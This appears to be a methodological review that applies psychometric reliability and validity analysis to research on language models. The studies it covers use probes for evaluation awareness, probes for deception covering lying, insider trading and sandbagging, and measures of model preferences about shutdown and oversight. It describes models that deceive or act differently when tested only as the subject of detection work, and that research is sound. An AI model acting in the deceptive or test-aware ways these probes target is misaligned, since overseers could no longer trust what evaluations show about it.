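The table above illustrates this division. Consistent differences between models would make the column averages differ, and differences between column averages account for 14% of the total squared deviation in the table. A framing pair that raised every model's score would have a higher row average, and differences between row averages account for 10%. The remaining 76% is the interaction between model and framing, meaning that different framings favour different models.

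The 14% overstates the models' share, because averages of three noisy scores would differ even if the models were identical. A variance component corrects for this. The mean square (squared deviation divided by its degrees of freedom) is 0.00058 for models and 0.00156 for the interaction. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by the number of rows estimates the variance due to the models. Here the estimate is negative, which analysts normally set to zero.

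Noël picked these three pairs to show different trends, so they are not a representative sample. But the full analysis leads to the same conclusion, with only 0.8% of the variance attributable to the model.

A main effect of framing does no harm if the aim is to rank models, since adding 0.05 to every score leaves the order unchanged. Only the interactions with the model matter. For a study that averages over k framing pairs and n item blocks, the generalizability coefficient is

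V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × framing)/k + V(model × items)/n + V(rest)/(kn)]

where each V is a variance component. With a single facet, this reduces to the Spearman-Brown formula. Claims about the absolute level of a score need a stricter coefficient that also counts the main effects as error. In a teaching example by Huebner and Lucht, one test question ranks people with a coefficient of 0.60 but measures their absolute level with only 0.26.

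Noël's coefficient is 0.018 for one framing pair and one item block. The reported coefficients imply that the variance from the model's interaction with framing is about 46 times the model's own variance, the variance from its interaction with items is about 3.4 times, and the remaining variance is about 5 times. The coefficient for other designs can also be calculated from these ratios.

| Framing pairs | Item blocks | Coefficient |
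|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.021 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 0.541 |
| Unlimited | 14 | 0.80 |

Noël reports the 0.018, 0.021 and 0.541. Comparing the last two somewhat exaggerates the advantage of more framings, because the 0.021 is for one framing pair while the 0.541 is for four item blocks. With one item block, unlimited framings would give 0.23, which is still about ten times the 0.021 for unlimited items with one framing pair.

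Psychologists often ask for a coefficient of at least 0.80. Noël estimates that about nine framing pairs would be enough if the models differ as much as their published scores do, but that assumption is generous. The published scores span 0.102 across the four models, while Noël's scores, averaged over framings, span only 0.023. If the smaller differences are the real ones, no number of framing pairs can raise the coefficient to 0.80 with four item blocks, and even with 28 blocks it would take several hundred pairs.

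The estimate of nine may also be too low because the formula treats framing pairs as independent. Each evaluation framing appears in six of the 36 pairs, so those six share its quirks. Accounting for this crossing lowers the coefficient for the whole design from 0.629 to 0.257. In a calculation that separates the two kinds of framing, the number of evaluation framings needed is 56.

### A trend that depends on the framing

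Across all 36 pairs, the correlation between score and model size runs from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive values and 15 negative ones. Chance alone could produce a range this wide. With only four models, if the scores were normally distributed and unrelated to size, every correlation between −1 and +1 would be equally likely, and 36 independent draws would typically span about −0.95 to +0.95. Noël also points out that the correlations from both published studies fall inside the observed range, but the range is so wide that almost any correlation would.

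Better evidence comes from repeating the analysis on different items. Noël split the scoring items in half 20 times and computed each framing pair's slope against model size on each half. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776, which the Spearman-Brown formula raises to 0.874 for the full set. The slopes would not have agreed if they were noise from the choice of items. So each framing pair produces a fairly stable trend across these four models, and the trend differs between pairs. The analysis does not test whether a pair would produce the same trend in four other models.

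The directions show the same pattern. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Directions that Noël built from the same framing pair on separate halves of the items had a cosine of 0.9995. A direction built from a single item was nearly the same as the full direction, with a cosine of 0.9925, which helps explain why adding items does so little. Directions from different framing pairs had an average cosine of only 0.37, which is an angle of about 68 degrees. The result was similar, 0.35, when Noël read only the last token, which prevents the framing's own words from dominating the average over tokens.

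The 0.37 figure includes pairs of directions that share one of their two framings. In Noël's breakdown, all 36 directions share 27.3% of their squared length, while 39.9% depends on the evaluation framing and 31.5% on the deployment framing. Two directions with no framing in common would therefore have a cosine of about 0.27. Unrelated directions in a space of this size would have a cosine near 0, so the framings share something. It could be the idea of being tested, or anything else that the evaluation framings have in common and the deployment framings lack.

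### Unstated choices in the pipeline

The papers leave out details a researcher needs to recompute a published score, including which layers count toward the maximum, whether to drop blank tokens before averaging, whether to shorten long prompts, and which characters mark the end of a line. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with the published description, and added version to the analysis as another facet. It accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. The coefficient was 0.526 for a fixed version but 0.041 when the result also had to hold across versions.

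During Noël's project, Windows-style line endings that had survived a file conversion changed how the models split the text into tokens, which reversed the sign of one of the main results. Chaudhary and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave GPT-OSS-20B the same prompts in three chat templates, the standard formats that mark who is speaking. The default template gave a much higher score than the other two. They suggest that the model's developers had optimised the default template, but the score still depends partly on the template.

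### The floor

None of these analyses shows how high a direction could score without any information about evaluation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a similar problem with probes for grammar. A probe that labels words as nouns or verbs might be reading grammar from the activations, or it might have memorised a label for each word. To measure memorisation, they gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The random labels contain no grammatical information, so the probe can succeed on this control task only by memorising them. They call the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task its selectivity.

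The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was therefore 26 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the neural network. The control also changed a conclusion about the language model, because accuracy was slightly higher at its first layer than at its second, but selectivity was higher at the second.

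*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a weakness in the reasoning behind control tasks. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a random-label task, even though other tests suggested that the probe was learning little by itself. The activations may contain enough information about each word to recover random labels, so solving the control does not guarantee that the probe did so by itself. Control tasks remain in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) subtracts the control probe's AUROC from the real probe's and uses separate controls for different shortcuts.

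A difference-of-means direction has no trained weights with which to memorise labels, so Noël adapted the control. In Manek's question set, each question appears with two different answer letters. The direction is the average of the differences between the two activations:

direction = average over questions of (**a**ᵢ − **b**ᵢ)

For the control, Noël multiplied each difference by +1 or −1 at random before averaging. This mostly cancels out any content that points the same way in every question. The prompts, layers and rest of the procedure stay the same. The floor is the average score over 200 such draws.

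Noël computed floors for four published scores under two ways of presenting the prompt, because Manek's released code contains both and does not record which one produced the results. The floors ranged from 70% to 116% of the published values. For the smallest model, the published score of 0.211 is 2.07 standard deviations above the floor of 0.148 under one presentation, but 0.18 above the floor of 0.206 under the other. For the 7B model, the published score of 0.190 is below both floors, 0.220 and 0.203. Three of the four scores exceed their floors by at least two standard deviations under one presentation, but none does so under both.

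This control suits Manek's questions because the direction from a single question has a cosine of only 0.138 with the full direction. It would work badly on a set whose items all give nearly the same direction. Randomly flipping signs would then mostly reproduce that direction or its reverse, and because the statistic ignores the sign, the floor would be too high.

A direction without relevant content can score well because the two kinds of test prompt differ in many ways at once. Let **δ** be the difference between their average activations, and S the sum of the coordinates' variances within a class. Along a random direction, the squared gap between the class averages, divided by the variance within a class, is about |**δ**|²/S. From this ratio, Noël predicted an average AUROC of 0.570 for a random direction at a single layer, and measured 0.599. Choosing the best of 24 to 36 layers and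 ignoring the sign raise the score further.

Most of the items labelled as tests are multiple-choice questions, while the items in the other class are requests from real users. Noël trained a classifier on word counts alone, without activations, and it separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" pointed to a test, and "write" and "me" to a user. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595. Training on these labels gave the word-count classifier an advantage, so its score is not directly comparable with a probe's. But any direction that responds to the format of a prompt will do well on this set, even if it has nothing to do with being tested.

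*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested this explanation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova trained a probe to separate benchmark questions from user requests. When she rewrote user requests as benchmark questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. Making the requests more formal without changing their structure had almost no effect. Training on both formats for both classes reduced the error on rewritten requests to 7.2%, which suggests that better training data can remove the format shortcut. But the new probe may still use another shortcut, because the conversational "evaluation" prompts all came from a single dialogue dataset and may differ from user requests in other ways.

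Some recent studies still use a single contrast. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built directions from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The best layer's AUROC exceeded 0.7 in all six models they tested, and they compared it with a random direction. But their test set contrasted user chats with questions from an honesty benchmark, so format could again have contributed. The correlation between the probe's score for a prompt and whether the model mentioned being tested never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was lower than a random direction's. Adding the direction to the activations did make models mention evaluation more often.

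### The published claims after correction

Chaudhary and colleagues' main result held up under the one correction Noël could apply. Across their 15 models, the score correlated with model size at +0.600. Larger models tend to have more layers, so picking the best layer inflates their scores more, which could have produced a false trend. Subtracting the expected inflation lowered the correlation only to +0.561, with a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.83 if the models are independent. Noël did not have the data or computing power to run the sign-flipping control on models of up to 70 billion parameters, and nobody has repeated the 15-model comparison with other framings. Scores from this one set of questions therefore plausibly rise with model size, but it is much less certain that awareness does.

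Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen models out of their main analysis because the small ones scored unusually high. They linked those scores to reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions in training. Noël's design can test this explanation, because a model that has seen the test items should score high under any framing. The smaller Qwen2.5 models outscored the larger ones under 18 of the 36 pairs, so high scores in small models are not enough to establish contamination.

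Manek's main claim is about which layer scores highest. In Qwen2.5, this peak moves from 97% of the way through the 3B model to 2% of the way through the 14B model. Noël found that scores are nearly flat across the layers around the peak, so its location is unstable. Resampling the items moved the peak across 26% of the layers in the median case and 83% in the worst. Noël concludes that this method can't establish a shift. Manek's largest shift is wider than the worst case, though, so resampling error may not explain all of it.

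Noël also reports that two of the released score files seem to have layers and items swapped. The sign of a published size trend depends on whether one swaps them back. Noël could find this and do the rest of the reanalysis only because both groups had released their files.

### How far the variance estimates generalise

The 0.8% and 0.018 come from four models in one family. Noël repeated the crossed design on two more families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, the second from a different developer. The coefficients below are for one framing pair and one item block. The Qwen2.5 coefficient is 0.012 instead of 0.018 because Noël recalculated it slightly differently to make the three comparable.

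| Family | Model sizes | Share of variance from the model | Coefficient | Correlations with size | Positive correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | 0.8% | 0.012 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 6 | 3.2% | 0.067 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | 13.1% | 0.263 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% |

In all three families, the interaction between model and framing accounts for a larger share than the model alone, and no coefficient is close to 0.80. The magnitudes differ greatly, though. In OLMo-2, scores rise with model size under most framings, and Noël calculates that ten framing pairs would bring the coefficient to 0.80 without any charitable assumption.

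Estimates from so few models are very imprecise. For a simple variance computed from four values, a 95% interval runs from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a similar coefficient of 0.251, computed from six models on four safety benchmarks, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Noël gives no interval for the 0.018. As a rough check, if the variance due to the model were 14 times the estimate, the coefficient would still be only about 0.2.

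The choice of models can also distort the result. The reliability coefficient for comparing model families with a single framing pair rose from 0.00002 to 0.640 when Noël added a fourth family, SmolLM2. Noël rejects the 0.640 because all the SmolLM2 models have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so the added family differed from the others in size as well as origin. Reliability again rose because the models being measured became more varied, while the instrument stayed the same.

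The framing components similarly depend on how much the framings vary. Noël wrote all twelve, and framings sampled from other researchers might vary less. The deception probes of Natarajan and colleagues were also far more sensitive to the instruction pair than to the layer, so the problem is not limited to Noël's wording. None of these results shows that models lack a representation of being tested, because Noël studied the score and not its causes.

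### Measured preferences of AI systems

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, August 2026) found a similar dependence on the instrument in models' stated preferences, without using activations. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and human oversight, using five kinds of prompt. For example, one kind asked for a choice between two outcomes, and another asked for an exchange rate between them. Each model answered every version five times. The main analysis covers five models because the other three, including Claude, gave too few usable answers.

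Hung studied each model's profile, meaning how it orders the 15 outcomes relative to other models. In these profiles, 87.6% of the variance depended on the kind of prompt. For comparison, Hung simulated data in which the kind of prompt had no effect, and 95% of the simulations gave less than 36.5%. One kind of prompt used once had a coefficient of 0.051, and five kinds used five times each had 0.348. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 kinds of prompt. As with Noël's items, repetition helped little. Doubling the repeats raised the coefficient from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the kinds of prompt would raise it to 0.516.

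The outcomes behind these averages differ widely. For human oversight, the coefficient was 0.894, so the models differed in largely the same way across prompts. For four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights, Hung could not distinguish any consistent difference between models from noise.

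## Difficulty scores for training images: correcting a correlation for noise

An auditor could test whether a deception probe is useful by recording how often a model lies on each of many prompts and correlating those rates with the probe's scores. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) describes a similar comparison, in which researchers rewrote test prompts to resemble ordinary use. It reports that larger models switched from deceptive answers to honest ones or refusals more often on the prompts whose probe scores rose most.

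Noise in either quantity shrinks such a correlation. The probe's score changes with wording and seed, and a lie rate based on five answers per prompt is imprecise. A correlation of 0.30 could mean that the probe tracks lying weakly, or that it tracks lying well and both measurements are noisy. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this shrinkage in 1904. The same paper also introduced the idea of reliability, according to *Charles Spearman* (Revelle, 2014).

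### Spearman's correction

Let the probe score be X = T + E and the lie rate be Y = U + F, where T and U are true scores and E and F are errors. A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of two standard deviations. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they add nothing to the covariance on average, so cov(X, Y) = cov(T, U). But they do increase the standard deviations. Since reliability is the true scores' share of the variance, SD(T) equals SD(X) times the square root of X's reliability, and the same holds for U and Y. Therefore

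observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Measurement noise shrinks the observed correlation. Spearman's correction reverses this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The early textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out that more observations do not reduce the shrinkage, so testing more prompts does not help. The auditor needs to take more readings per prompt or apply the correction.

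Suppose the observed correlation is 0.30 and the reliabilities are 0.5 for the probe and 0.6 for the lie rate. The corrected correlation is 0.30/√(0.5 × 0.6), or 0.55. If the auditor had estimated the probe's reliability from a small sample and got 0.1, the corrected correlation would have been 0.30/√(0.1 × 0.6), or 1.22, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

Impossible values can occur at moderate reliabilities too. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) describes a study of 488 sixth-graders in which two self-concept questionnaires correlated at 0.57, with reliabilities of 0.56 and 0.55. The corrected value is 1.03. This could mean that the questionnaires measure the same trait, but sampling error explains the value equally well. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* simulated psychological tasks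 with a true correlation of 0.80 and found corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72.

Some researchers correct for noise in only one of the two measures. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) corrects for noise in clinical questionnaires but not in the language-based scores it compares them with, because the reliability of those scores is uncertain. Correcting for noise in both the lie rate and the probe's score estimates how closely lying would track a noise-free version of the score. Correcting only for noise in the lie rate estimates how closely lying tracks the score the auditor has, which matters more to someone who plans to use the probe as it is. In the example, that correlation is 0.30/√0.6, or 0.39. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) also corrects only one measure, then replaces any result beyond ±1 with the nearer limit. A reader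 who sees only the replaced value cannot tell that the correction produced an impossible correlation.

Researchers can avoid division by assuming a true correlation and using the formula to calculate what they would observe. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) tested whether irrelevant text in a prompt affects the same questions in different models, and found correlations near zero. On one benchmark, all eight models had reliabilities of at least 0.75, so noise would have reduced a true correlation of 0.30 to no less than 0.22. Noise alone therefore could not explain the near-zero results.

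### Seventy impossible correlations

The clearest example of the danger comes from image classification. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) studied classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a standard set of 50,000 training images in 100 classes. Researchers sometimes score how difficult each training image is so that they can discard the less useful ones. One such score, EL2N, is the size of the classifier's prediction error early in training. Another, dynamic uncertainty, is how much the classifier's predicted probability for the correct class fluctuates during training. Retraining with a new random seed changes both scores.

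Within each class, Li and Ni averaged each score over two seeds, correlated the two scores across about 500 images, and applied Spearman's correction. The corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1 in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

Some estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative, down to −0.06. A true reliability cannot be negative, but the estimate can be, because it is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement between seeds to the spread between images, and that ratio can exceed 1 by chance. Since a negative number has no real square root, Li and Ni replaced any product of reliabilities below one billionth with one billionth, which multiplies the observed correlation by about 31,600. This replacement almost certainly produced the 24,000.

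Reliabilities indistinguishable from zero explain at most three of the 70 impossible values, though. Only three classes had a reliability that failed a lenient significance test, which an estimate of about 0.06 was enough to pass. The true correlation between the scores is probably high, so even a modest underestimate of reliability can push the corrected value past 1. Both scores also came from the same training runs and shared some of their noise. Li and Ni use the count to illustrate the failure and do not treat the values as usable estimates.

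### Why the error stays infinite with separate seeds

Li and Ni prove that the correction's mean squared error remains infinite even if the correlation is computed on some seeds and the reliabilities on others, so that the same noise does not affect both. This is true even if one counts only the cases in which both estimated reliabilities are positive.

Separate seeds make the numerator independent of the denominator, but the denominator can still be arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose an estimated reliability falls between 0.01 and 0.02 in 1% of repetitions. Near zero, the chance of falling in a band is roughly proportional to the band's width, so the estimate falls between 0.005 and 0.01 in about 0.5% of repetitions, between 0.0025 and 0.005 in about 0.25%, and so on. The square of the corrected correlation is inversely proportional to the reliability, so it doubles from each band to the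 next while the probability halves. Each band therefore adds about the same amount to the average squared error, and since there are infinitely many bands, that average is infinite.

The proof does not require normally distributed noise. In practice, the problem matters when there are few units (images here, prompts in the audit) and reliability is low, because the chance of an estimate near zero falls exponentially as units are added. Clipping the result to ±1 makes the error finite but can still leave it larger than the error without correction.

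### Testing the reliabilities first

Li and Ni's remedy starts with a test of whether each reliability is above zero. The test compares the variation between units with the variation between repeated readings of the same unit. If the reliability were zero, the ratio of the two would follow a known distribution, and the reliability passes only if the observed ratio exceeds 90% of that distribution. If either reliability fails, the researcher reports the uncorrected correlation and says the correction was not applied.

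If both reliability estimates pass, the researcher divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of their upper 90% confidence bounds, instead of the estimates. The larger denominator makes the correction smaller, so the method tends to correct too little. The researcher then clips any result still beyond ±1.

Suppose the auditor has 50 prompts and averages three readings of each. An estimated reliability must then exceed about 0.26 to pass. The estimate of 0.1 fails, so the auditor reports the uncorrected correlation of 0.30 instead of 1.22. Estimates of 0.5 and 0.6 pass, and using their upper bounds of 0.64 and 0.71 gives a corrected correlation of 0.44 instead of 0.55. With 500 prompts, the bounds would be tighter and the corrected correlation would be 0.51.

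Li and Ni ran 2,000 simulations for each of several settings. In the settings below, each unit has three readings, and their average has a reliability of 0.2 for both measurements. The middle columns give mean squared errors.

| Units | True correlation | No correction | Spearman, clipped to ±1 | Li and Ni's method | Correction declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 94% |
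| 50 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 50 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 87% |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 86% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 | 0.4 | 0.105 | 0.07 | 0.048 | 12% |

With 500 units, the method more than halves the mean squared error, from 0.105 to 0.048. The typical error is still about 0.22, which is large when the true correlation is 0.4. With 100 units or fewer, the method mostly makes no correction, which avoids the damage of a bad correction but leaves the correlation shrunk by noise. In the row with a true correlation of 0.8, the uncorrected number is far too low. The absence of a correction is therefore no evidence that the relationship is weak.

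The confidence levels assume that true scores and noise are normally distributed and that every unit is equally noisy. In the simulations, heavy-tailed noise made little difference, but when the noise increased strongly with the score, upper bounds that should have held 90% of the time held only 79% to 84% of the time. Li and Ni advise checking for this pattern and, where it is strong, also computing a bound by resampling the units and using the larger of the two bounds.

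A corrected correlation also needs an interval that allows for uncertainty in the reliabilities, which the usual interval treats as known. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, gives a wider interval that can be computed from published summaries. For an observed correlation of 0.6 and two reliabilities of 0.5, all estimated from 100 people with five-item tests, the usual 95% interval is 0.95 to 1 and the wider one is 0.84 to 1. When reliability is low, an interval that allows for this uncertainty may exclude almost no values. In Li and Ni's simulations with a reliability of 0.2, one such interval had an average width of about 1.9 out of a possible 2.

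### Errors that both scores share

Spearman's derivation fails if the two errors are correlated, because they then add to the covariance:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(rel X × rel Y) + error correlation × √((1 − rel X)(1 − rel Y))

*Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) derives an equivalent formula for biological measurements, where a mistake in preparing a sample can affect everything measured in it. Suppose the probe and the lie rate are truly unrelated, with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 as before, but their errors correlate at 0.5. The observed correlation is 0.22, all of it due to shared error, and Spearman's correction raises it to 0.41. Researchers could subtract the shared part if they knew its size, but they can't work that out from the reliabilities.

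On CIFAR-100, the errors of the two difficulty scores, EL2N and dynamic uncertainty, correlated at 0.28 when both scores came from the same training run. In a simulation with two seeds, a single-seed reliability of 0.5 and a true correlation of 0.7, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the corrected estimate by 0.15. Li and Ni therefore took EL2N from one run, dynamic uncertainty from a second, and the reliabilities from two others. Across all 50,000 images, their method raised the observed correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. Spearman's correction gave between 0.89 and 0.98, depending on how they assigned the runs. The true correlation is unknown, so the agreement between the two methods does not establish that either is accurate.

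An auditor who scores a transcript with a probe and then labels the same transcript as honest or deceptive has the same problem, since an odd phrase could affect both the score and the label. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.565 between changes in a probe's reading and changes in a model's forecast. Both changes came from the same 1,792 pairs of runs, so chance differences between the runs could have contributed to the correlation. Reading the probe on one set of sampled responses and counting lies in another would prevent errors peculiar to one response from affecting both measurements.

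Correcting for noise would not remove errors that come from the prompt. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares probe scores for statements with how often a model playing a historical persona defends them when challenged. Its authors worry that some statements are more plausible than others, which could raise both measures. A statement is just as plausible on every rerun, so neither more seeds nor separate samples would help. The researcher would have to compare statements of similar plausibility.

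### From images to probes

The formulas and the warning about dividing by a reliability near zero apply to any pair of scores. The 70 impossible values, the 0.28 error correlation and the corrected 0.88 are results for two scores from one kind of image classifier, and they do not predict how large these errors will be for a deception probe.

Audits also tend to have fewer independent units. Li and Ni had about 500 images per class, whereas a study of whether models with higher probe scores lie more often has one unit per model. With ten models and three readings each, an estimated reliability would have to exceed about 0.49 to pass the test, so a noisy probe's correlation would usually go uncorrected. Prompts built on the same scenario are not independent, and counting them separately would make the test too easy to pass.

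### Which choices to average over

Li and Ni also propose that researchers decide which choices count as repeated readings before they analyse the data. Under their rule, researchers average over a choice if its options are interchangeable and the reported result does not name it. They report each option separately if the result names the choice, as "accuracy with two solved examples in the prompt" does, or if they are in doubt.

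Li and Ni's evidence comes from language models answering multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 percentage points with no examples in the prompt and led by 16.6 with two examples. Averaging the two settings gives Qwen a lead of 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals in 270 comparisons on four benchmarks, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them. All but one of the reversals involved Llama-3.2-3B, whose accuracy on ARC-Easy recovered when the same two examples appeared as earlier turns of a chat. The count therefore mostly reflects one model's trouble with one format. In simulated benchmarks where the settings agreed, reporting them separately identified the right winner for only 89.5% of pairs, while averaging did so for nearly all.

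Results for a deception probe can be averaged over seeds and equivalent rewordings of an instruction, but insider trading and role-playing are different kinds of deception and need separate results. It is less clear whether to average over Noël's framings. A claim that a model is "aware of being tested" doesn't specify a framing, which suggests averaging. However, Noël found that different framings gave stable and conflicting trends with model size, which is reason to doubt that they are interchangeable. Under Li and Ni's rule, a researcher in doubt would report results for each framing.

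## Sixteen deception probes: one trait or several?

If a probe that detects one kind of deception can miss another, kinds such as insider trading and role-playing need separate results. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan and colleagues built probes for 16 kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery. They concluded that no single probe detects every kind well and that organisations should build one for the kind that worries them most. But deception could also be a single trait that all these probes measure poorly. In the 1950s, psychologists worked out what evidence would distinguish one poorly measured trait from several separate ones.

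### Convergent and discriminant validity

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) points out that every test combines a trait with a method. A score on an anxiety questionnaire reflects anxiety, but also habits such as agreeing with whatever a questionnaire states. Two questionnaires can therefore correlate because they measure the same trait or because they share a format. A test has convergent validity if it correlates with different methods of measuring the same trait, and discriminant validity if it does not correlate too strongly with measures of other traits. Checking both requires measuring at least two traits with at least two methods each. The table of correlations among all these measures is called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

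Suppose researchers use two probes to score 500 responses, one for lying and one for role-play, where the model speaks as a character. After each response, they also ask the model "Did you lie?" and "Were you playing a part?", and record the probability it gives to "yes". The numbers below are invented, and those in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Lying, probe | Role-play, probe | Lying, question | Role-play, question |
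|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying, probe | (0.90) | | | |
| Role-play, probe | 0.70 | (0.88) | | |
| Lying, question | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.80) | |
| Role-play, question | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.45 | (0.82) |

The probe and the question correlate at 0.35 for lying and 0.40 for role-play. Campbell and Fiske require such values to be clearly above zero, which they are with 500 responses. They should also exceed the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method, here 0.30 and 0.28, and they just do. But they should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method too, and those are 0.70 for the probes and 0.45 for the questions. The lying probe agrees far better with the role-play probe than with the model's own answer about lying. Random error is not to blame, since Spearman's correction raises the 0.35 only to 0.41. (The last of the four criteria, that the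 traits show the same pattern of correlations under every method, needs at least three traits.)

Real tests often fail in this way. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated one another's honesty. The honesty ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with ratings of "school drive", almost as high as their own reliability of 0.80, but only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty.

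### Sixteen probes, one method

Natarajan and colleagues took their 16 kinds of deception from a 1991 taxonomy and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write an honest and a dishonest instruction for each. For concealment, one instruction tells the model to be open about the basis for its claims, and the other tells it to hide how it knows things or leave out context. Another 34 pairs reworded the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty without focusing on any one kind of deception.

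On Gemma-2-9B, as on Llama, the instruction pair explained far more of the variance in probe performance (70.6%) than the set of training statements did (2.5%). Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect intent rather than content. This inference is weak because changing the instruction pair can change both the kind of deception and the words that describe it. The performance of a probe that responded only to the wording of its instructions would also depend heavily on the instructions and hardly at all on the statements.

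Natarajan and colleagues used every probe to score the responses in ten deception datasets, then grouped the probes whose scores correlated. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies formed one group, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.97. A looser group contained bluffing, concealment, impersonation, overt lies, partial truths and dishonesty under pressure, with correlations as low as about 0.5. Backstabbing, hoaxes and pretence formed a third group, and counterfeiting was in a group of its own. They suggest that the 16 prompts correspond to a smaller number of "deceptive intent" directions.

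The groups do not match the instructions' meanings very well. For example, the dishonest instruction for counterfeiting is to make up fake sources or evidence, and the one for forgery is to fabricate details or evidence. These instructions are nearly the same, but the two probes ended up in different groups.

The seven control probes, for behaviours such as joking, protecting privacy and admitting ignorance, raise a bigger doubt because they correlated with one another at 0.47 to 0.84. Natarajan and colleagues take it as a good sign that the controls grouped apart from the deception probes. But joking and protecting privacy have little in common, so much of the correlation between their probes probably comes from using the same model, layer and training statements, which the deception probes also share. Pooling the ten datasets may have added to the correlations. If every probe scores long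 role-played answers above one-word answers, all the probes will correlate, whatever they detect within each dataset.

All the scores come from probes, so they fill only the same-method part of the matrix. High correlations there could reflect a single trait or a strong effect of the shared method.

### Choosing the best probe afterwards

With Apollo's original instructions, the mean AUROC over the ten datasets was 0.689. Natarajan and colleagues chose the best single probe using 150 responses held out from three of the datasets, and it reached a mean of 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Choosing the best of the 16 probes separately for each dataset gave a mean of 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the original instructions. The largest improvement was on a set of lies about well-known facts, where the probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697, compared with 0.374 for the original instructions.

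The reported gain of 0.108 overestimates what matching achieves, because the researchers picked each winner using the same labels on which they scored it. If all 16 probes had a true AUROC of 0.70 on the set of well-known facts, which has 125 dishonest and 84 honest responses, the standard error would be about 0.036. With independent errors, the highest of the 16 estimates would be 1.77 standard errors too high on average, so the winner would score about 0.76. The probes score the same responses, so their errors are correlated, which reduces the inflation. At a correlation of 0.8, it drops from 0.063 to 0.028, about a quarter of the reported gain.

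The 0.032 may be off in the other direction. A probe chosen on three datasets is not necessarily the best single probe for all ten, so both ends of the range for the true gap between one probe and many could be lower.

To check whether the winners were stable, Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, picked the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The same probe came first on both halves 45% of the time, against 6.25% by chance, so some of the differences between probes are real. The rankings agreed almost perfectly on instructed deception and poorly on a set where the model doubles down on a lie. However, ranks do not measure the size of the gain. The AUROC of each chosen probe on the half not used to choose it would have given a fair estimate of the gain to replace the 0.108.

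A test on synthetic data avoids the problem by fixing the match in advance. For each of the 16 kinds of deception, Natarajan and colleagues prompted the model either to deceive in that way or not to, using wording unlike the training instructions. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with about three expected by chance, and it beat the probe with Apollo's instructions for 12. Knowing the kind of deception therefore helps somewhat, but the model was again lying on instruction, much as in the training data. Campbell and Fiske place reliability (agreement between very similar methods) and validity (agreement between very different ones) at two ends of a scale, and this test is closer to the reliability end. Probes built for other kinds of deception also did well on several of the synthetic sets, including evasion and forgery. Natarajan and colleagues read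 this as a sign of some shared signal.

### Transfer between datasets

If deception is one trait, a good probe trained on one kind of deception should detect the others. A 2026 replication tested this on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using the role-playing, insider-trading and sandbagging responses that Apollo had released. On new responses from the dataset used for training, the probes had mean AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. Over the 30 tests on a different dataset, the mean was 0.468.

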